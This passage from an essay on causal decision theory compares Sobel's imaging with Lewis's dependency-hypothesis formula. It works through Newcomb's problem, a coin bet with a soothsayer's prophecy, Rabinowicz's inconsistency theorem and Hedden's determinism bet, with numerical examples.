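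Schwarz's charitable interpretation is that Sobel never meant to strengthen the counterfactual. On this interpretation, Sobel believed that ordinary English conditionals have a causal reading, and he mentioned causal consequences to show that he meant this reading. Schwarz doubts that any such reading exists, because it would make "if A were the case, A would be the case" false whenever A is not the case, unless A could cause itself. But he thinks many people at the time assumed there was one, including Gibbard and Harper.

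The charitable reading also fits the general form of Sobel's theory better. In imaging, the shares from each world add up to 1 by definition, so no credence can be lost. The causal clause still serves as a warning against backtracking, but it can't be a further condition a world must meet before its value counts. On this reading, Sobel's theory is closer to its rivals than his definition makes it look, and the chance conditional is what remains distinctive.

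### When a partition gives the right answer

A real agent can't consider every possible world, so she has to group worlds into broader circumstances, and some groupings can give wrong results. In Newcomb's problem, she might use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences of 0.99 and 0.01. If she weights each act's value in each circumstance by these credences, she gets 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, the same as the evidential values. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Lewis with a more extreme example. If she groups together all the worlds that are equally good, every act gets the same score, because the circumstances already settle how well things turn out.

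In 1989 Sobel proved two theorems about when such a calculation gives the same U(A) as the sum over worlds, and he returned to them in *Analyses Of Expected Utilities in A Causal Decision Theory* (1991). The first keeps the familiar form, in which one evaluates the act in conjunction with each circumstance S:

U(A) = Σ C(S)U(A and S)

This theorem holds only for partitions of a certain kind, such as "the box is full" and "the box is empty". With the credences in the table above, that partition gives 500,000 and 501,000. Sobel considered this theorem the more useful one for applications such as Newcomb's problem.

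The second theorem holds for every partition, but replaces the conjunction with a conditional utility:

U(A) = Σ C(S)U(A given S)

We can see why this works if we take U(A given S) to be the utility that A would have for an agent who had just learned S. The two-stage calculation gives each world a score for A and averages the scores by credence. The result is the same whether we average over all the worlds at once or average within each circumstance first and then combine those averages.

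The partition into right and wrong predictions is now harmless. Given that the prediction is right, the agent is equally likely to be in a world where she takes one box and it is full or one where she takes two and the opaque box is empty. Two-boxing would get her $1,001,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, an average of $501,000. One-boxing would get her $1,000,000 or nothing, an average of $500,000. The averages are the same given that the prediction is wrong. These averages depend on her learning S before she supposes the act, so that supposing the act can make a right prediction wrong.

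Joyce later got the same independence from partitions by supposing the act before dividing up the possibilities instead of after. On the supposition that the agent takes one box, the prediction is right exactly when the box is full, so "right" has a weight of 0.5 rather than 0.99, and one-boxing is again worth 500,000.

Lewis's formula has the same form as Sobel's first theorem, with dependency hypotheses as the circumstances. But Lewis uses the formula to define U, so he has to say what a dependency hypothesis is before an act can have a utility. Sobel defines U by worlds and their weights, so he can choose a partition for convenience.

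## Cases in which the theories give different answers

Gallow proves that Lewis's formula and Sobel's give every act the same utility under three conditions, with Lewis's full patterns as the dependency hypotheses:

- At every world, there is a fact about what the chances would be if the agent performed each act.
- Sobel's weights are those chances.
- The agent has no inadmissible evidence, so her credences conditional on an act and a dependency hypothesis match the chances.

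The urn game violates the first condition, so Lewis's formula gives no answer. If the agent has inadmissible evidence, both formulas give an answer about what she should do, but the answers can differ.

### A fair coin and a prophecy

Here is an invented example. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and will toss it whatever the agent does. She can bet on heads, which is worth 100 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, or she can decline, which is worth 60 either way. She is certain that the chance of heads is ½ whether or not she bets. But a soothsayer with a good record has told her that she will win if she bets, and her credences are now:

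| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She bets | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| She declines | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional on betting, her credence in heads is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

On Lewis's theory, the only dependency hypothesis to consider is that the chance of heads is ½ whatever she does. Her credence in it is 1, so U(bet) equals V(bet), which is 0.8 × 100 = 80, and she should bet.

Sobel's formula, with the chances as weights, gives a different result. Half of every world's credence goes to the world where she bets and the coin lands heads, and half to the world where she bets and it lands tails. This includes worlds where she bets anyway, so the prophecy does not affect the value of betting. Betting is worth 50, and she should decline.

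Sobel's formula gives a third result if we add *centring*, the rule that supposing an act changes nothing at worlds where the agent already performs it. The 0.4 and the 0.1 in the top row then stay where they are, and only the 0.5 in the bottom row splits evenly. The probability of heads is then 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, so betting is worth 65 and she should bet.

| Method | Credence in heads, supposing she bets | Value of betting | Advice |
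|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's formula | 0.8 | 80 | Bet |
| Imaging without centring | 0.5 | 50 | Decline |
| Imaging with centring | 0.65 | 65 | Bet |

Without the prophecy, all four credences would be 0.25, all three methods would value the bet at 50, and she should decline. The agreement doesn't depend on these numbers. Within a dependency hypothesis K, centring keeps the credence of the AK-worlds where it is and spreads the rest of K's credence over them according to the chances. If the agent's credences in the AK-worlds already match the chances, spreading their credence again doesn't change the total. So Gallow's second condition is stronger than it needs to be. Centred weights give the same utilities as Lewis's formula whenever the other two conditions hold, even though they are not chances.

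With the prophecy, the centred figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the agent's credence that she will bet: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. The advice therefore depends on what she expects to do, which is awkward because she is still deciding. If her credence in betting were 0.2, and her credence in heads conditional on betting were still 0.8, the bet would be worth 56 and she should decline. She should bet only if her credence in betting is above one third.

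### Which answer is right

In *Subjunctive conditional probability*, Schwarz (2018) gives several cases that count against using the bare chances. In one of them, you can toss a fair coin and score 1 for heads and −1 for tails, or leave it alone and score 0. You are confident that you will toss it, and you have rational grounds for thinking heads more likely than tails. Schwarz thinks you should toss. On uncentred imaging, the toss is worth 0, the same as leaving the coin alone, so you have no reason to toss it.

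Another case concerns a cat that spent the night in one of two rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation was 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2, but the cat survived. Going by the chances alone, the credence that it would have survived if it had stayed in room 2 is 0.02. Schwarz thinks this credence should be above one half, because the cat quite likely was in room 2 and it did survive. Centring also gives a credence above one half. If the rooms were equally likely beforehand, the cat's survival raises the credence that it was in room 2 to 2/3, and the credence that it would have survived there is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.67.

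But centring isn't enough for a third case, Morgenbesser's coin. A fair coin has landed heads, and you didn't bet on it. If you had bet on heads, you would have won, provided that your betting wouldn't have affected the toss. Centring doesn't apply because you didn't bet, and the chances give only a ½ probability that you would have won. To get the right answer, we have to hold fixed how the coin landed.

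We can do the same with the prophecy. If betting can't affect how the coin lands, the agent should presumably use her overall credence in heads, which is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. Centred imaging gives the same figure, but only because declining gives her no evidence about the coin. Suppose the soothsayer had predicted heads outright, so that both rows of the table were 0.4 and 0.1. Her overall credence in heads would then be 0.8. Lewis's formula would give the right value for the bet, 80, while centred imaging would still give 65. So Lewis's formula and centred imaging each give the wrong value in one version of the case, and uncentred imaging gives the wrong value in both.

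Schwarz considers repairing Lewis's formula by replacing the agent's present credences conditional on AK with the ones she would have had before getting any evidence. He finds that this only brings the chances back into the formula, which gives 50 for the bet and 0.02 for the cat. He concludes that such cases are a problem for imaging as well as for Lewis's formula, since it's hard to see where the weights could come from if not from chances or prior credences.

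Lewis knew about the difficulty, and Schwarz quotes his 1981 remark that cases of possible foreknowledge are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that these cases raise no new problem for causal decision theory, and that some of the trouble lies instead in our theories of what to believe on a supposition. The coin case fits that description, since all three methods assign the same values to the outcomes and differ only in the probability they give to heads on the supposition that she bets.

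### Rabinowicz's theorem and the status of centring

Lewis had suggested forming his dependency hypotheses by grouping worlds together when every act has the same image at each of them. With centred images, this doesn't work for the coin. At each of the two worlds where she bets, one with heads and one with tails, supposing that she bets leads only to that same world, so the two belong in different groups. The two worlds where she declines differ in the same way when we suppose that she declines. All four worlds therefore end up in groups of their own, and two of the groups contain no world where she bets. When A is betting, V(AK) is undefined for those two groups, so Lewis's formula gives no value for betting.

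Lewis can reply that these groups aren't dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis describes how things depend on the act, not which act the agent performs, so it has to be compatible with every act. In this example, the dependency hypothesis is that the chance of heads is ½ whatever she does.

Rabinowicz had raised the general problem in 1982. As Lewis reports the result, three assumptions are inconsistent: every act is compatible with every dependency hypothesis, images are sometimes "blurred" over several worlds, and images are centred. To see why, we again treat worlds with the same images as one hypothesis. Suppose that betting has a blurred image at some world w. If betting is compatible with w's hypothesis, then she bets at some world v that has the same images as w. By centring, supposing that she bets leaves v's credence on v. Since w has the same images as v, all of w's credence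 must go to v too, which contradicts the assumption that the image at w is blurred.

In *Philosophical Papers Volume II* (1986), Lewis accepted one of Rabinowicz's criticisms and rejected another. He admitted that grouping worlds by their images gives hypotheses about how everything depends on the agent's acts, whereas his own cover only what she cares about. He thought this difference didn't matter, because he could have used the more detailed hypotheses throughout.

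Lewis rejected the charge of inconsistency because he had never accepted centred images. He did accept centring for counterfactuals, which says that if A is true at a world, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true there just when B is. Suppose that at some world the agent bets and the coin lands heads. Lewis can say that "if she were to bet, the coin would land heads" is true at that world, and still divide the world's credence evenly between heads and tails when she is deciding whether to bet. He can do this because his decision theory uses counterfactuals about chances, not about how the coin would land.

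It's harder for Sobel to separate the two kinds of centring because, as Lewis notes, Sobel used the same images for counterfactuals and for decisions. If heads gets a share of only ½ at the world just described, then on Sobel's reading the coin might have landed tails if she had bet, and it is not true that it would have landed heads. So he would have to accept both kinds of centring or give up both.

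Sobel's theory seems not to have included centring, though the evidence is not conclusive. He thought the shares are in many cases simply chances, and the chance of heads is ½ even at worlds where the coin lands heads. Also, in a 2009 volume in Sobel's honor, Rabinowicz, who knew the theory well, presented centred chances as an improvement on the existing proposals.

Centred chances, as *Letters from Long Ago* explains them, depend on what happens after the choice as well as before it. Suppose that an act has a 0.999 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.001 chance of a disaster worth −1,000, and that the agent performs it and the disaster happens. The act's utility at the actual world is 8.99 by the ordinary chances, but −1,000 by the centred ones, because the disaster followed. Rabinowicz found the second answer more satisfactory. It is the natural one if the utility of an act at a world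 is meant to measure how well the act turns out there. It doesn't imply that the agent decided badly, since her expected utility still averages over worlds where all went well.

Rabinowicz conceded that centred chances are hard to define precisely, and that they change the advice only in rather peculiar cases. As the coin example shows, centring can change an agent's expected utilities only if her credences differ from the chances, so whether to centre the chances rarely matters in practice.

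### Listwa's argument for imaging

Listwa thinks Lewis's formula fails to yield advice in more cases than Rabinowicz had found. His counterexample, the Faulty Signal Problem, belongs to a class of decisions with what he calls counterfactual asymmetries. He concludes from it that a genuinely causal decision theory needs imaging. He argues that Lewis's method of conditionalizing shares evidential decision theory's view of the agent as someone who produces evidence by acting. Imaging instead requires her to suppose that she performs the act, and to respect her own causal beliefs in supposing it.

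A bet from Brian Hedden (2023), which Gallow discusses, shows one way an asymmetry between counterfactuals can cause problems even without blurred images. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you will take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
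| Take bet B | win $10 | lose $1 |

The top-right outcome is very unlikely. The bottom-left one is impossible, because you can't take B if the laws and the initial state entail that you take A. Suppose that you take A. Then Q is true and you win $1, and if you had taken B you would have lost $1. Now suppose that you take B. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if you had taken A, a small breach of the actual laws would have led you to do so. The laws of that world would not have entailed your choice, so Q would have been false and you would have lost $10.

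There are therefore two dependency hypotheses. On the first, A would win $1 and B would lose $1. On the second, A would lose $10 and B would lose $1. But the first seems to be true only at worlds where you take A. V(AK) is then undefined for the combination of bet B with the first hypothesis, and Lewis's formula gives bet B no value. On Sobel's theory, one only has to follow each act from each world. If p is your credence that you will take A, then:

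U(A) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

U(B) = −1

Bet A is better if p is above 9/11, and bet B is better if p is below it.

Gallow gets the same numbers from Lewis's formula, but has to work hard to find a world where you take B and the first hypothesis is true. He imagines a world that contains only you and trillions of your duplicates, all facing this decision. You take B and all the duplicates take A. If you had taken A too, everyone in this position would have taken A, and by Lewis's standards that regularity would have been a law, so Q would have been true. As long as you give this world some tiny credence, V(AK) is defined. Giving it some credence follows Lewis's own policy of never letting such credences fall to zero, but Sobel's formula provides the number directly, with much less work.

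So Listwa has a point about coverage, and the coin case gives some support to his diagnosis, since Lewis's formula there just reproduced the evidential value. But his larger conclusion doesn't follow. Schwarz shows that Lewis's formula is itself a form of imaging, in which the weights at each world are the agent's credences conditional on the act and on the dependency hypothesis true at that world. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* also counts Lewis's theory among those that value an option on the supposition that the agent takes it. Lewis and Sobel can therefore both describe deliberation as supposing an act. They disagree about where the weights come from, and the choice between 50 and 65 shows that imaging needs further rules to determine them.

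### Causal or counterfactual

According to Gallow, Hedden used his bet as part of a broader argument that counterfactual decision theory, which is essentially the theory of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, is better than causal decision theory "properly so-called", such as the theories of Lewis and Skyrms. He argues that Q and its negation are dependency hypotheses because they concern only the laws and the initial state, which you can't influence. Bet B pays $9 more than bet A whether Q is true or false, so causal decision theory would have to reject A, even if you were almost sure that you would take A and win.

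Gallow answers that B dominates only if it is better in every column, and taking B has no possible outcome in the first column. For the same reason, Q can't be one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which must be compatible with every act. Gallow doesn't deny that the advice is strange. The advice depends on your credence about your own choice because of Lewis's account of counterfactuals, and Hedden's theory would give the same advice if it used that account. On a different account, the microscopic details of the distant past would have been slightly different if you had chosen differently. Taking A would then make Q true and win $1, so every version of causal decision theory recommends taking A.

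A simpler objection concerns acts that you value for their own sake. Before dinner you can go for a walk or sit at home. You care only about whether you walk and whether dessert, which is already in the kitchen, is cake or jello. Walking doesn't cause itself, so Hedden suspects that a theory that evaluates acts by their causal consequences would leave out its value. Gallow applies Lewis's formula, using values of 4 for a walk and cake, 2 for a walk and jello, 2 for staying in and cake, and 0 for staying in and jello. If cake and jello are equally likely, walking is worth 3 and staying in is worth 1. The formula uses the value of the combination of the act and the dependency hypothesis, so it includes the act's own value.

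Hedden's other objection concerns a case in which you could throw a rock at a window. He admits that every existing version of causal decision theory tells you not to throw it, but he thinks this departs from the idea of choosing acts for the results they are likely to cause. Gallow replies that this was never quite the idea. Causal decision theorists care whether your choice affects whether the window breaks, not which throw breaks it, though Lewis and Skyrms occasionally wrote as if they meant particular causes and effects. Gallow also argues that all the founders accepted counterfactual versions of their theories.

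Gallow has the stronger case in this exchange, but one real disagreement remains, over Lewis's middle position on chances. Hedden is inclined to think that there is always a fact about what would happen if you acted differently. In case there sometimes isn't, he makes two suggestions, one of which is to use imaging. The resulting theory is Sobel's and Joyce's, except that it sums over outcomes instead of worlds, and Gallow proves that the two sums are equal if outcomes settle everything the agent values. Hedden objects to Joyce only for calling himself a causal decision theorist.
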